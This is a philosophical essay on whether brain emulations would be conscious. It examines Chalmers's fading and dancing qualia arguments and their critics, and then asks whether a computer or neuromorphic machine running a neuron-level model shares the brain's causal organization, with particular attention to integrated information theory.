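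The dancing qualia argument can also be used against the claim that Robot has no experience, since the switch would then make experience alternate between vivid and faint. In 1995 Chalmers thought dancing qualia was a stronger argument than fading qualia. According to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025), Chalmers had reversed that ranking by 2010.

### Falling off a cliff one neuron at a time

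Against the premise about sudden loss, Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, argue that a smooth law can produce an abrupt change. A system may spend most of its time near a stable state, and a tiny change in its conditions can abolish that state. Mogensen discusses their example, in which H is the vividness of someone's experience and L reflects the number of active neurons:

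dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Experience is steady when the right-hand side is zero. This happens when H is zero and, for some values of L (which can be negative), when L + H² − H⁴ = 0. At L = 0, the stable level of vividness is 1. As L falls to −1/4, that level falls to about 0.71. Below −1/4, the only steady level is zero, so losing one more neuron can eventually take a person from fairly vivid experience to none.

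Chalmers had considered such cases and replied that in every fundamental law we know, one quantity depends continuously on another, so there will be intermediate cases. Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation, and that H still passes through every value between 0.71 and zero. The equation also implies that the fall begins very slowly if L is only just below the threshold. A person who had lost one neuron too many would therefore have fading experience and unchanged behaviour for some time, as Joe does. The example shows that a sudden loss needn't involve a discontinuous law, but it does not avoid the problem of fading.

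Mogensen also questions whether experience that switches on and off would be so bizarre. Some researchers think ordinary consciousness consists of separate frames with gaps between them. Nobody would notice the gaps, because there would be no experience during them. This makes the switching less strange, but it doesn't explain why the switching should depend on one particular neuron.

### How wrong Joe could be

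Searle tries to allow that the patient's experience fades without concluding that the patient is mistaken about it. In his version, a patient finds his conscious experience shrinking as chips replace his neurons. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. His beliefs about his experience are true, but they no longer control his body.

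Chalmers replies that there is nowhere in the brain for these new beliefs to be. The patient's remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the operation, when they supported the belief that he could see. Searle presumably doesn't think that the chips are amazed. The patient's horror would therefore correspond to nothing in his brain, and only a very strong dualist could accept that. (Searle also suggests that the chips might paralyse the patient. In that case they would have failed to preserve his organization, and Chalmers's principle wouldn't apply.)

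Other critics accept that Joe is wrong but deny that this is so implausible. Chalmers says that rational people generally judge their experience accurately when nothing is wrong with them, and that nothing is wrong with Joe. According to Mogensen, Block (2023) argues in *The border between seeing and thinking* that something is wrong with Joe, because the processes he uses to examine his experience are misfiring completely. Chalmers would say that they work as well as anyone's, since Joe has the same functional organization as a healthy person. Block replies that this begs the question by assuming that only a difference in functional organization could count as a defect. Mogensen thinks Chalmers needs a firmer basis for his claims about introspection. He also says that something bizarre is obviously happening to Joe, and he wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

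Anton syndrome seems to be a real case of the error that Chalmers finds implausible. Patients are blind but deny it, and apparently believe they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired and that they make things up, whereas Joe is sensible in conversation. Another difference is that Anton patients lack visual information, so they can't reliably describe what is in front of them, while Joe can. The syndrome shows that people can be unaware of a massive loss of experience, but not that this can happen when all their abilities are intact.

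Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, observes that the argument is meant to persuade people who are unsure whether Robot is conscious. Robot says that it is, so these people must already doubt that such statements are reliable when they come from silicon. They should have similar doubts about a system that is one neuron short of being Robot. They trust Chalmers at one end of the series and distrust Robot at the other. The argument depends on their trusting Joe, who is in the middle, but it gives them no way to decide how far to extend either attitude from the ends.

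Schwitzgebel also has a simple explanation of how Joe could be wrong about his own experience. Suppose that one part of the brain produces judgements about experience by sending queries to other parts, and that Joe still has the biological version of it. If his silicon visual cortex produces no experience of red but sends back the same signal as a biological one, he will still judge that he is experiencing red. Schwitzgebel compares this to someone with excellent eyesight who looks at a red tree through a device that turns red light into green, and unsurprisingly says that the tree is green. He admits that introspection is unlikely to be so simple, but thinks the point also holds on more complicated accounts.

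This seems to me the most damaging objection to premise 5. Chalmers presents the reliability of introspection as something we have learned from ordinary cases, all of which involved biological brains. However, the explanation also creates a problem for people with ordinary brains. If the signal would be the same with or without experience, their judgements about their own experience are correct only because they happen to be made of the right material.

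Schwitzgebel doesn't reject Chalmers's conclusion, but he prefers what he calls a Copernican argument. It assumes that the universe probably contains many behaviourally sophisticated species with very different structures. If only a few of them were made of the right material for consciousness, humans would have to be remarkably lucky to be among those few. This is a reason to think that more than one material can support consciousness, though not that every material can.

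### One Bob or two

van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance!*, accuse the dancing qualia argument of confusing a change of experience with an experience of change. They imagine a man called Bob who has a switch between his own visual cortex and a silicon one. They call the whole system "CarboBob" when it includes the biological cortex and "SiliBob" when it includes the silicon cortex. CarboBob sees an apple as red and SiliBob sees it as blue. Flipping the switch replaces one system with the other, so the experience changes. But this doesn't mean that either system experiences the change.

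They argue that neither would. To notice a change, Bob must compare what he sees now with what he saw a moment ago. Psychological evidence suggests that people remember how something looked by reusing some of the mechanisms they saw it with. If so, SiliBob uses his silicon cortex to remember the apple and remembers it as blue, so as far as he can tell, it has always been blue.

Their second example is a switch that destroys Bob's whole brain and instantly replaces it with a copy in the other material. The copy would be the same even if no earlier brain had existed, so the earlier brain's experience can't affect what the copy notices. The argument about memory doesn't depend on how much of the brain the surgeons replace, or on whether there are one or two Bobs. It therefore still applies if someone objects that Chalmers limits the switch to a tenth of the brain precisely to exclude cases like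 this one.

Their objection explains why Bob reports no change, but if there is only one Bob, he is still mistaken in believing that the apple looked the same a second ago. He is right about his present experience but badly wrong about his recent past, which may be easier to accept than a failure to notice colours changing before one's eyes. Schwitzgebel points out that we already miss small changes like this. Someone may see a slightly different shade of maroon after a blink and have no memory or concept precise enough to register the difference. A change from red to blue is much larger, and Chalmers can still say that a rational, attentive person wouldn't be so mistaken about it.

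### Neither vivid nor faded

Mogensen disputes premise 3, that experience must either vanish at one step or fade. Chalmers's series looks like the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Chalmers says his argument is different because he allows for a continuum of cases and gives a separate reason to rule out the ones in the middle. Mogensen accepts this but thinks Chalmers has misdescribed the middle of the series. He divides it into three stages.

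| Stage | The original vivid experience | Any other experience | Conscious at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few neurons replaced | Definitely present | Definitely absent | Definitely |
| Around the middle | Indeterminate | Definitely absent | Indeterminate |
| Nearly all replaced | Definitely absent | Definitely absent | Definitely not |

On this account, there is no fact about whether Joe has the original vivid experience, and he definitely has no other experience, such as seeing a tepid pink. So it is never true that someone in the series is conscious and wrong about what their experience is like. Nor is it true of any particular neuron that experience was present before its replacement and absent afterwards. On some theories of vagueness, the statement that the subject has the original experience becomes a little less true with each chip.

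Mogensen shows why someone who holds a biological view might accept this. Water is a liquid made of H₂O, and another liquid wouldn't be water just because it behaved the same way. Similarly, an experience might be a particular pattern of activity across a brain. As the surgeons work, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of brain activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some point it is indeterminate whether they have a bronze of Aristotle, but they never have a bronze of someone else.

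Joe will still insist that he is definitely conscious. Mogensen replies that Robot insists on this too, and that Chalmers's principle is a generalization about conscious people. It doesn't cover someone who is neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious, since there are no agreed examples of such a person to generalize from.

Many philosophers, including Chalmers, deny that there could be borderline cases of consciousness. Their view resembles the objection that experience is too exact to be a coarse state. Mogensen answers that consciousness evolved gradually, so a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious life would be hard to believe. He adds that "brain activity" is obviously vague, so anyone who identifies consciousness with brain activity has good reason to expect borderline cases.

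Joe would be unlike any familiar case of indeterminate consciousness, however. Someone falling asleep may be on the border between a very dim experience and none, but Joe would be on the border between experiencing the full colour and noise of a basketball game and experiencing nothing.

### Faint handwriting and bright socks

On one theory of vagueness, called epistemicism, every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can know. Replacing one particular neuron would then turn a brain into something else, and vivid experience would suddenly disappear. Mogensen doesn't think this would be so bad. He imagines repeatedly writing that someone is wearing bright yellow socks, pressing less hard with the pencil each time. The writing gets fainter, but it still describes bright yellow socks until it can no longer be read. Similarly, the physical basis of an experience could change gradually while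 the experience stayed vivid until it disappeared.

Experience also represents things, and might do so in a similar way. As the surgeons replace Joe's neurons, whatever carries his experience could deteriorate while the uniforms it presents to him stayed just as bright. Mogensen adds that people learn about their experience mainly by attending to what it presents. Someone who tries to examine their experience of a blue sky usually ends up attending to the blue of the sky. Joe would therefore have little chance of noticing the deterioration, and his failure to notice it would not be baffling.

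The analogy shows that a sudden loss of vivid experience would be intelligible, but it does less to show that such a loss is likely. A reader can see that handwriting is faint, whereas Joe's experience is supposed to deteriorate with almost no difference to what it presents or to what he can notice about it. It is therefore unclear in what sense his experience is fainter. Nick Bostrom has suggested that Joe has less experience of the same quality, much as there is more pain when more people are in pain. Mogensen objects that this doesn't avoid the dilemma, because either the quality stays the same through the final step and Robot is conscious, or it stays the same only until that step and experience disappears suddenly.

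### Replacing only the visual neurons

Mogensen's reply is hardest to defend if the surgeons replace all the neurons that carry visual information before any others. Joe's hearing still depends on living neurons, so it seems natural for someone with a biological view to say that he hears the crowd but has no visual experience. But he says, and apparently believes, that he sees the players perfectly well. On that view, he would be definitely conscious and massively wrong about his own experience, as Chalmers claimed.

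To avoid this, Mogensen needs an assumption he calls neural holism, on which the parts of a brain-wide pattern, such as the activity that carries sound, are conscious only because they belong to an overall pattern of brain activity. Replacing the visual neurons therefore can't remove sight and leave hearing behind. Joe both sees and hears if his overall pattern still counts as brain activity, and does neither if it doesn't. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, then every experience he might be having is indeterminate too.

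This doesn't imply that ordinary blind people can't hear. When someone loses their sight through damage to the visual cortex, the overall pattern of living brain activity that remains contains no visual information, whereas Joe's pattern includes visual information carried by silicon.

Mogensen derives neural holism from the view that a person's total experience at a given moment is basic and its parts are conscious only because they belong to it. This view would explain why sights, sounds and pains occur together in one experience. Chalmers accepts it with some caveats, so he can't easily object to Mogensen's use of it. The main scientific alternative to holism is that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. If that is right, people may have visual experiences that never reach the processes responsible for reports, and introspection is less reliable than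 Chalmers needs it to be. Mogensen concludes that both holism and this alternative cause problems for the argument, though he allows that there may be a position between them.

Holism is nevertheless hard to accept, because it implies that replacing enough visual neurons could make it indeterminate whether a person still has a headache, even if every neuron involved in pain is untouched. To escape Chalmers's argument, defenders of the biological view must accept either this implication or Block's view that Joe is wrong about his own experience.

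### From perfect chips to a coarse emulation

Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to emulations that have the brain's organization at a fine enough grain. Chalmers stipulates that each chip does exactly what its neuron did. If no chip could do this, perhaps because neurons do something that no computer can calculate, he says his principle would still be true but no silicon isomorphs would exist for it to cover. The argument therefore provides no evidence that a level 4 model, which tracks neuron firing and synaptic states, captures everything important. In the fruit fly model, one type of cell apparently depended on neuropeptides, which the model left out. If surgeons replaced those cells in a living fly with chips that also omitted neuropeptides, the fly's feeding would change, and the fly would no longer be an isomorph of the original.

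A similar problem arises if the chips omit the effects of adenosine, which makes people sleepy. As the surgeons replaced more neurons, the patient would feel less sleepy in the evening and would say so. The patient wouldn't be massively wrong about their own experience, because their reports would change along with it. So the argument doesn't rule out a coarse emulation having different experiences wherever its functioning differs from the brain's.

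The argument can support the premise that small differences in organization make at most small differences to experience, which defenders of emulation also need. If an emulation's organization were very slightly wrong, it would say and think almost exactly what the person would have. If its experience had nonetheless faded to almost nothing, it would be nearly as badly mistaken about its experience as Joe is about his. Anyone who finds Joe's case incredible should find this one incredible too. Whether a computer running a program has the organization that a brain full of chips would have is a separate question.

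### Replacing larger and larger blocks

Surgeons could also replace neurons in blocks. Suppose they remove a cluster of a thousand neurons and install a device that produces the same outputs at the same times for every sequence of inputs, but has no parts that correspond to the individual neurons. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before. If the person's experience fades, they will be as wrong about it as Joe. So if Joe's error is a good reason to think that chips replacing single neurons preserve experience, it seems an equally good reason to think that this device does.

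The same reasoning applies to a block of a million neurons, then to the whole visual cortex and finally to the whole brain. The last step leaves a single device that matches a person's inputs and outputs but may have nothing else in common with that person. The device could be Block's machine, which looks up its answers. The reasoning would then imply that Block's machine is conscious, which counts against the reasoning.

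Chalmers's 1995 definition of fine-grained functional organization doesn't clearly exclude coarser replacements from the series, because a description that treats each block as a single component still determines what the person is disposed to do. Mogensen also notes that coarser replacements might preserve fine-grained functional organization under this definition. In Chalmers's single-homunculus case, tiny people take over the work of neurons and then double up on their tasks until only one is left. This case is different because the remaining homunculus keeps a written record of the state of every component, whereas a block device needn't contain such a record.

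The device doesn't have to be a lookup table, which would be too large to build. For a block with 100 incoming fibres, each of which may or may not carry a spike in each of 100 milliseconds, the table would have to cover 2^10,000 possible inputs, or about 10^3,010. No physical object could store that many entries. The device could instead be a compact artificial network trained to imitate the block, like the networks that predicted the spikes of a simulated pyramidal neuron.

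A defender might also say that once surgeons have replaced the whole brain, nothing is left to form judgements, so nobody is wrong. Chalmers says something similar about a Robot with no experience. This may explain why the argument fails for the last few blocks, but not why it would fail when the surgeons have replaced only the visual cortex. At that stage, the patient can still think and reason with ordinary neurons, and sincerely reports seeing red.

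Chalmers could answer that this patient isn't functioning normally, because the inside of the visual cortex is no longer organized correctly. But the rest of the brain can't detect the defect, and Block says the same about Joe. If a hidden difference in organization can explain a massive error about experience, a defender of the biological view will ask why a hidden difference in chemistry can't do the same.

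The alternative is to accept that the device supports visual experience while it is connected to the rest of the brain. This would support the case for coarse emulation, since even a level 3 model, which keeps only the average activity of groups of neurons, might be good enough for some areas if its outputs were accurate. But someone who accepts this must either agree that experience would continue after the whole brain was replaced or explain at which replacement it would not.

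The problem already arises with a single neuron, since a chip that matches only its inputs and outputs leaves out the computation in the neuron's dendrites. Functionalists who think this computation matters to experience have no more reason to accept the chip than to accept a device that replaces a whole block of neurons. The thought experiment therefore can't show that the single neuron is the right grain for emulation. Chalmers's stricter wording, which requires a grain fine enough to determine what *causes* behaviour, would exclude many block devices, but that requirement needs a separate defence.

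### Sufficient under the laws of nature

Chalmers concludes that, under the actual laws of nature, functional organization is enough for experience, and for the same kind of experience. On this view, which he calls nonreductive functionalism, experience depends on organization but need not be reducible to it.

He gives two reasons why the arguments can't establish anything stronger. First, fading and dancing qualia seem intelligible, so showing that they are very unlikely doesn't show that they are impossible in every sense. Second, the arguments start from the fact that a particular person with a biological brain is conscious. Even if logic required every system with that person's organization to share their experience, it would still be a fact about our world that the person has any experience at all.

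Nonreductive functionalism is therefore compatible with both physicalism and property dualism, the view that experience is a further, non-physical property of physical systems. A dualist can accept the whole argument and add that special laws connect each organization with its experiences. Physicalist functionalism makes the stronger claim that experience is itself physical and depends on no physical facts except those about organization. Someone asking only whether an emulation would be conscious doesn't need this stronger claim, since any emulation engineers build will obey the actual laws of nature.

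## Whether running a model of a brain gives a computer the brain's organization

The chips in Chalmers's thought experiment form a physical network, with one chip for each neuron and a link wherever one neuron affected another. Most plans for whole brain emulation would instead use an ordinary computer, whose processors update stored numbers in turn. Both machines could run the same level 4 model and give the same answers. Does the ordinary computer have the brain's causal organization, or does it only contain a description of it?

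Suppose neuron A excites neuron B. In a brain, A releases a chemical that changes B's voltage. In the network, A's chip sends a pulse to B's chip. In an ordinary computer, A and B are numbers stored in two places in memory. A processor reads both, calculates B's new number, writes it over the old one and goes on to the next neuron. The charges that store A's number never act directly on the charges that store B's. A supercomputer has many processors doing this at once, but far fewer than a brain has neurons.

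### Storms and water pipes

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese answering questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols. The answers are perfect, but the man doesn't understand them, and Searle thought a computer following the same rules would understand no more than the man does.

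Searle considers one reply, the "brain simulator reply", that is close to whole brain emulation. In it, the program reproduces, neuron by neuron, the firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by imagining that the man in the room operates a set of water pipes. Each connection corresponds to a synapse, and the man follows rules about which valves to open until a Chinese answer comes out. Searle thinks that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the system copies the formal pattern of the firing but lacks the brain's causal power to produce understanding. He allows that a machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think.

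Searle also points out that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave them drenched, so he sees no reason to expect a simulated mind to be a real one. In *Consciousness* (2015), the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch say they think a computer that simulates a brain has no experience, just as a computer that simulates a giant star doesn't bend space-time around itself.

The pipes are a stranger case than the storm because they are a physical system with a part for every synapse. In Searle's story, though, the man does a processor's job. He consults the rules and opens each valve, so the water in one pipe doesn't open the next valve. If the flow in each pipe opened the right valves in others, the system wouldn't need the man, and the pipes would be the same kind of network as Chalmers's chips. Searle would presumably still deny that they understood anything, but he could no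 longer say that they only simulated the brain's pattern of causes. He would have to explain which other causal power they lacked.

Chalmers (2012) replies to the storm example by distinguishing properties that depend only on a system's pattern of causes, which he calls organizational invariants, from properties that depend on what the system is made of. Wetness depends on the material, so simulated water isn't wet, but a simulated calculator does add. The storm example shows that some properties don't survive simulation, but it doesn't show that consciousness is one of them. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) makes a related distinction between duplicating a system and realizing its organization. A computer that runs a brain model is not a duplicate of the brain, but it might still realize the organization that experience depends on.

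### When a computer implements a model

Chalmers's reply works only if the computer has the brain's pattern of causes. On his account, a physical system implements a formal model if it realizes the organization the model describes. This requirement covers every transition in the model, including those that do not occur on a particular run.

Without that last condition, almost anything would implement almost any program. Putnam argued that if we may label states as we like, we can match the successive states of a rock with those of a computer. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, give multiplication as an example. To multiply, a system must give the right product for other numbers too, not just go once from a state labelled "3 and 3" to a state labelled "9". A film of a brain at work fails the same condition, because painting out a neuron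 in one frame wouldn't change the next frame.

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers argues that a neuron-by-neuron simulation on an ordinary computer passes this test. A voltage in the computer's memory stores each neuron's state. If the voltage for neuron A had been different, the voltage for neuron B would have been different on the next step, as the model requires. This influence is causal even though it passes through a processor. Neurons in a brain also affect one another through intermediate steps, since the chemical that A releases must cross a gap and bind to a receptor before it can change B.

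A small system that Kanai and Ma analyse shows what the processor adds. It has two units, x and y, and an input, u, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step the units follow two rules:

new x = old y

new y = 1 if exactly one of old x and u is 1, and 0 otherwise

If x is 0, y is 1 and u is 0, the next state is x = 1 and y = 0. A processor that overwrites x before calculating y will use the new x and get y = 1. To avoid this, it must keep a copy of the old values until it has finished the round. The computer therefore has extra parts, and during each round its memory passes through combinations of values that match no state of the original system. If a technician changed the stored x at the wrong moment, the processor would overwrite the change.

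Chalmers's definition can accommodate this by counting only the states at the end of each round. Kanai and Ma add the stricter requirement that the states be real divisions in the machine, which affect how it responds when someone interferes with it, and not groupings that an observer has chosen. They think two registers that permanently hold x and y would meet this requirement.

It is less clear that a large program on a real computer would have the brain's organization. Chalmers suggests that each component should correspond to a separate physical region, but computers constantly copy numbers between different kinds of memory, so the number for a given neuron may occupy several places within a second. One can still trace the number, but this requires following the computer's records of where it stores data as well as its wiring. Kanai and Ma leave open whether an ordinary computer qualifies.

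Searle and others object that what a machine computes depends on who is using it. Campero and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit whose output is 5 volts only when both its inputs are 5 volts. It computes "and" if 5 volts means "true", and "or" if 0 volts means "true". This is a problem for theories on which consciousness depends on what a machine's states mean. It is less of a problem for Chalmers's view, because relabelling the voltages doesn't change the causal relations between them.

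The condition about unused transitions creates a harder problem, which the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised in 1989. If we removed every part of a computer that does nothing on one particular run, everything that happened on that run would be the same. But the computer would respond wrongly to other inputs, so it would no longer implement the program. It seems odd that removing parts that did nothing could remove an experience. Kanai and Ma reply that a part counts only if it helps to produce the system's current state, so spare machinery never mattered. This deals with spare parts bolted onto a machine, but many instructions in an ordinary program also go unused on any given run, so their rule may exclude more than they want.

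### One homunculus and a heap of paper

Chalmers uses his single-homunculus case, also from *The Conscious Mind*, as another argument that the processor makes no difference. When one of the tiny people takes over a neighbour's job, it records the current state of each of the two neurons on a separate slip of paper and updates the slips in turn. After enough of these takeovers, a single homunculus remains and runs around the skull, reading and rewriting billions of slips.

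The slips now depend on one another in the same pattern as the neurons did. The last homunculus acts as a processor and the slips are its memory, so the arrangement is a computer running a neuron-level emulation. Chalmers thinks that any experience here would belong to the whole system and that what the homunculus understands is irrelevant. He says the same about the man in Searle's room.

This is another gradual series, so it has the strengths and weaknesses of the replacement argument. However, the physical process changes much more here than when chips replace neurons, because the series starts with billions of things acting at once and ends with only one acting. Chalmers's definition of organization includes how each state depends on earlier ones, but not whether the changes happen simultaneously.

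Timing may matter to whether a computer has the brain's organization. Campero and colleagues classify timing and simultaneity as requirements that go against the letter of computational functionalism but not its spirit. They quote their co-author Derek Shiller, who asks what would happen if someone paused a computation for 1,000 years midway through an experience. An ordinary computer simulating a brain creates similar but very short pauses, since the processor leaves each simulated neuron idle while it updates the others. A functionalist who thinks these gaps matter could require more processors or dedicated circuits without requiring living cells.

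### Integrated information theory

Tononi and his colleagues think the physical arrangement matters more than this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, he proposed the theory in 2004, and it requires physical and not merely functional integration. The theory starts from features that its supporters find in every experience, such as its unity, and infers what a conscious physical system must be like. Leaving out most of the mathematics, one assesses a system as follows:

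1. Take a set of interacting units and work out how far its present state constrains its own possible past and future states.
2. Find the way of cutting the set into parts that reduces this constraint least. The size of that reduction is φ (phi), the set's integrated information.
3. Compare φ with that of every overlapping set, at every grain. Only the set with the highest value is conscious, and the detailed structure of causes and effects within it fixes what the experience is like.

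If some cut makes no difference, φ is zero. This happens whenever influence runs only one way between two parts, because a cut in the other direction removes nothing. A feed-forward network, in which signals never loop back, therefore has a φ of zero however intelligently it behaves.

Searle objected that information exists only relative to an observer. According to *Consciousness and Automated Reasoning* (2020), Koch and Tononi replied that they measure differences that matter to the system itself, not information in the ordinary engineering sense.

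Under integrated information theory, functional equivalence is not enough to preserve consciousness. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes three circuits that work like tollbooths, each opening a gate after counting eight coins. All three have three internal units and pass through the same cycle of overall states, but their units are connected differently, so the theory assigns them different causal structures. This example doesn't conflict with Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance, because his definition of organization includes how individual components depend on one another. Testing his principle requires a computer that tracks every component of the system it simulates.

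### Four gates and a computer of 117

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) provide a closer test by comparing pairs of systems made of simple on-off units. In each pair, one system was a basic computer that simulated the other. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) gives the sizes and results for one pair.

| | Simulated system | Computer that simulates it |
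|---|---|---|
| Logic gates | 4 | 117 |
| φ of the whole | Above zero | Zero |
| What is conscious, on this theory | The whole system, to a tiny degree | At most separate fragments, such as memory registers and the clock |

The computer does everything that the four gates do, but the causal structures of its fragments are unrelated to the gates and would be the same whatever the computer was simulating. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could simulate our behaviour, and possibly even the neurons in our brains, without having our experience.

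A computer might have zero φ because, for example, its clock ordinarily drives the rest of the machine but nothing else in the machine drives it. Tononi and Koch, in an earlier version of their paper (2014), suspect that a real computer's hardware would break up into many tiny complexes with low φ, because each element of a digital circuit connects to only a few others.

Nobody has calculated φ for a real computer or a brain. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, says that a rigorous calculation is feasible only for very small networks, typically of three to six units, because the number of states, subsets and cuts grows exponentially. A system of 117 on-off gates has about 10^35 possible states. One can still show that such a system has a φ of zero by finding a single cut that makes no difference to it. Extending the result to an emulation on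 commercial hardware requires an argument that all such machines can be cut in the same way without effect, and a different design might not allow this.

### Where a system's causal power peaks

Chalmers has asked why a computer couldn't qualify as conscious at a higher level of description. Under the theory, we look for the highest φ at any grain, and a computer running a brain model can also be described in terms of the model's neurons. If these virtual neurons affect one another as real ones do, φ should be high at that grain.

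The theory does allow a coarse description of a system to score higher than a fine one. Hoel and colleagues had earlier found that causal power can be stronger at a coarse grain, and *Can the macro beat the micro?* (Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to integrated information. A system with four states shows how this can happen with effective information, a simpler measure than φ. From any of states 1, 2 and 3, the system moves at random to one of those three, while state 4 always leads back to itself. If we set the system to each state equally often, knowing its current state gives us on average about 0.81 bits of information about the next. If we treat states 1 to 3 as a single state, the system has two states that each always lead back to themselves, and the current state gives us a full bit. The coarse description scores higher because it removes noise that made the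 causes less reliable.

Tononi's group has since developed a procedure for finding a system's units, which chooses each unit's grain to maximize the φ of the whole system. The units of a brain might be neurons rather than molecules. A supporter of the theory could then agree that level 4 is the right grain for describing a brain and still deny that a level 4 program on an ordinary computer is conscious.

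In answer to Chalmers's question, Campero and colleagues report that φ stays low at every level of an ordinary computer, because even the virtual neurons affect one another only through underlying components such as the processor. Because every interaction involves the same processor, the machine can't be divided into one physical unit per neuron. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that integrated information theory implies a computer lacks consciousness even when it runs a flawless simulation of a human brain. Under the theory, adding molecular detail to the program wouldn't make the computer conscious.

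Kanai and Ma question this way of choosing units. They argue that starting from a computer's hardware elements is an outsider's decision, since combinations of elements might better capture the machine's own organization. They also question the rule that only the grain with the highest φ can be conscious. Without that rule, a simulation might have experiences at its own coarse grain, whatever was true of the underlying circuits. They don't claim to have disproved the rule, but the theory's conclusion about emulation depends on it.

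### If the theory is false

The best-known objection to the theory as a whole starts from the fact that a feed-forward network can reproduce the inputs and outputs of a network with feedback, if the number of steps is limited. The two would behave identically in every experiment, but the theory implies that only the network with feedback could be conscious. In *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, Hanson and Walker (2019) construct feed-forward systems whose internal states also correspond to those of the originals. If behaviour and reports are the only evidence of consciousness, it is hard to see how anyone could test the claim that feedback makes the difference.

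This objection is also a problem for functionalists who care about internal organization. Kanai and Ma point out that a single register serves as y throughout their two-unit system, whereas the feed-forward version needs a new y for every step. They regard this as a real difference in organization, but it would be no easier to detect from the system's answers.

Another objection is that the theory implies that the wrong things are conscious. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a large enough regular grid of simple logic gates could have more integrated information than a human brain, although it does nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Most people would take this as evidence against the theory. The theory also had mixed results in the 2025 experiment that compared it with global workspace theory. Albantakis notes that critics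 have distinguished a "weak" version, in which researchers look for signs of integration in the brain, from the "strong" version, in which experience is identical to a causal structure. The weak version could succeed without implying anything about computers.

If the strong version is false, a φ of zero is no reason to think that an emulation lacks experience, but the emulation might lack it anyway. Findlay and colleagues would still have shown that a computer can match a system's function while the physical causes inside the computer are arranged very differently. Someone could think that this arrangement matters for consciousness without accepting any formula for measuring it.

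### Three kinds of functionalism

Godfrey-Smith thinks some of the brain's interactions probably matter to experience, and the parts of a conventional computer don't interact as neurons do. Besides sending signals to particular cells, neurons take part in large-scale rhythms of electrical activity, which many inputs can alter together. He says an artificial system would need to have such properties, "not just" model them. A program can represent a rhythm accurately even though nothing in the computer oscillates that way. He thinks the machine would need different hardware from today's computers, though it wouldn't have to be alive or made of the same materials as a brain.

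This position can still count as functionalist. Schwitzgebel, in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, separates three views that people often run together.

| View | What is enough for a mental state | Is a digital emulation guaranteed to have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bare functionalism | The right causal relations to stimuli, behaviour and other mental states | No, since some of these relations may not be computational |
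| Computational functionalism | The right computational structure | No, since the computation may have to be analogue |
| Digital computational functionalism | The right digital computation | Yes, if the model includes that computation |

A bare functionalist can agree with Searle that a simulated oven doesn't cook a turkey. Schwitzgebel compares pain to poison. A substance that doesn't tend to make anyone ill isn't a poison, and a state that doesn't tend to cause actual screaming or avoidance might not be pain. On this version of functionalism, an emulation that controls a robot could be in pain, but the same program with a simulated body could not.

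I find the requirement for a real body hard to accept as it stands. A person who is awake but paralysed can be in terrible pain without moving. A bare functionalist will say that the person's brain state would still cause screaming if the muscles worked. But the emulation's state would also cause screaming if an engineer connected it to a robot, so it already seems to have the same tendency.

Requirements on the system's internal workings are harder to meet. If the relevant causal relations include a physical rhythm or a continuously varying quantity, connecting the computer to a robot won't supply them. A reader of Schwitzgebel's post suggested that the difference between digital and analogue should disappear, because a digital computer can approximate an analogue one as closely as we like. This is a good reply if only the values matter, since the brain's own noise limits how precise they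 need to be. But someone who thinks experience depends on a quantity that really varies continuously can reject any approximation, though they need to explain why experience would depend on that.

### The same model on brain-like hardware

With brain-like, or neuromorphic, hardware, we can vary the physical organization while keeping the model fixed. Suppose a company has a good level 4 model of someone's brain. It can run the model on an ordinary computer or build a machine with a separate circuit for each neuron, where the circuits affect one another directly, and both versions will give the same answers.

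| View | On an ordinary computer | With a circuit for each neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Conscious, if level 4 is fine enough | Conscious, if level 4 is fine enough |
| Integrated information theory | Not conscious as a whole | Conscious, if its causal structure is close enough to the brain's |
| Godfrey-Smith | Probably not conscious | Possibly conscious, if it also has brain-like rhythms |
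| Searle | Not conscious just by running the program | Conscious only if its parts have the brain's causal powers |

The entries for integrated information theory follow its supporters' statements. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense that we are. According to *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of the theory, Tononi and Koch have claimed that a neuromorphic device with brain-like connections and dynamics would be conscious but an equivalent emulation on a conventional digital computer would not. Campero and colleagues warn that an argument against consciousness in digital machines may not apply to neuromorphic ones.

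However, a machine can be called "neuromorphic" without having the brain's organization. SpiNNaker, built at the University of Manchester, runs its neurons as software on a large number of small conventional processors. IBM's TrueNorth chip has about a million model neurons, but each of its cores uses shared circuitry to update 256 of them in turn. BrainScaleS, developed in Heidelberg, comes closer because its neurons have their own analogue circuits. Neuromorphic machines also usually send spikes as addressed messages along shared lines, because a separate wire for every synapse would be impractical. If consciousness depends on physical causes, as some theories hold, each of these shortcuts might matter even if none of them changes the pattern of spikes.

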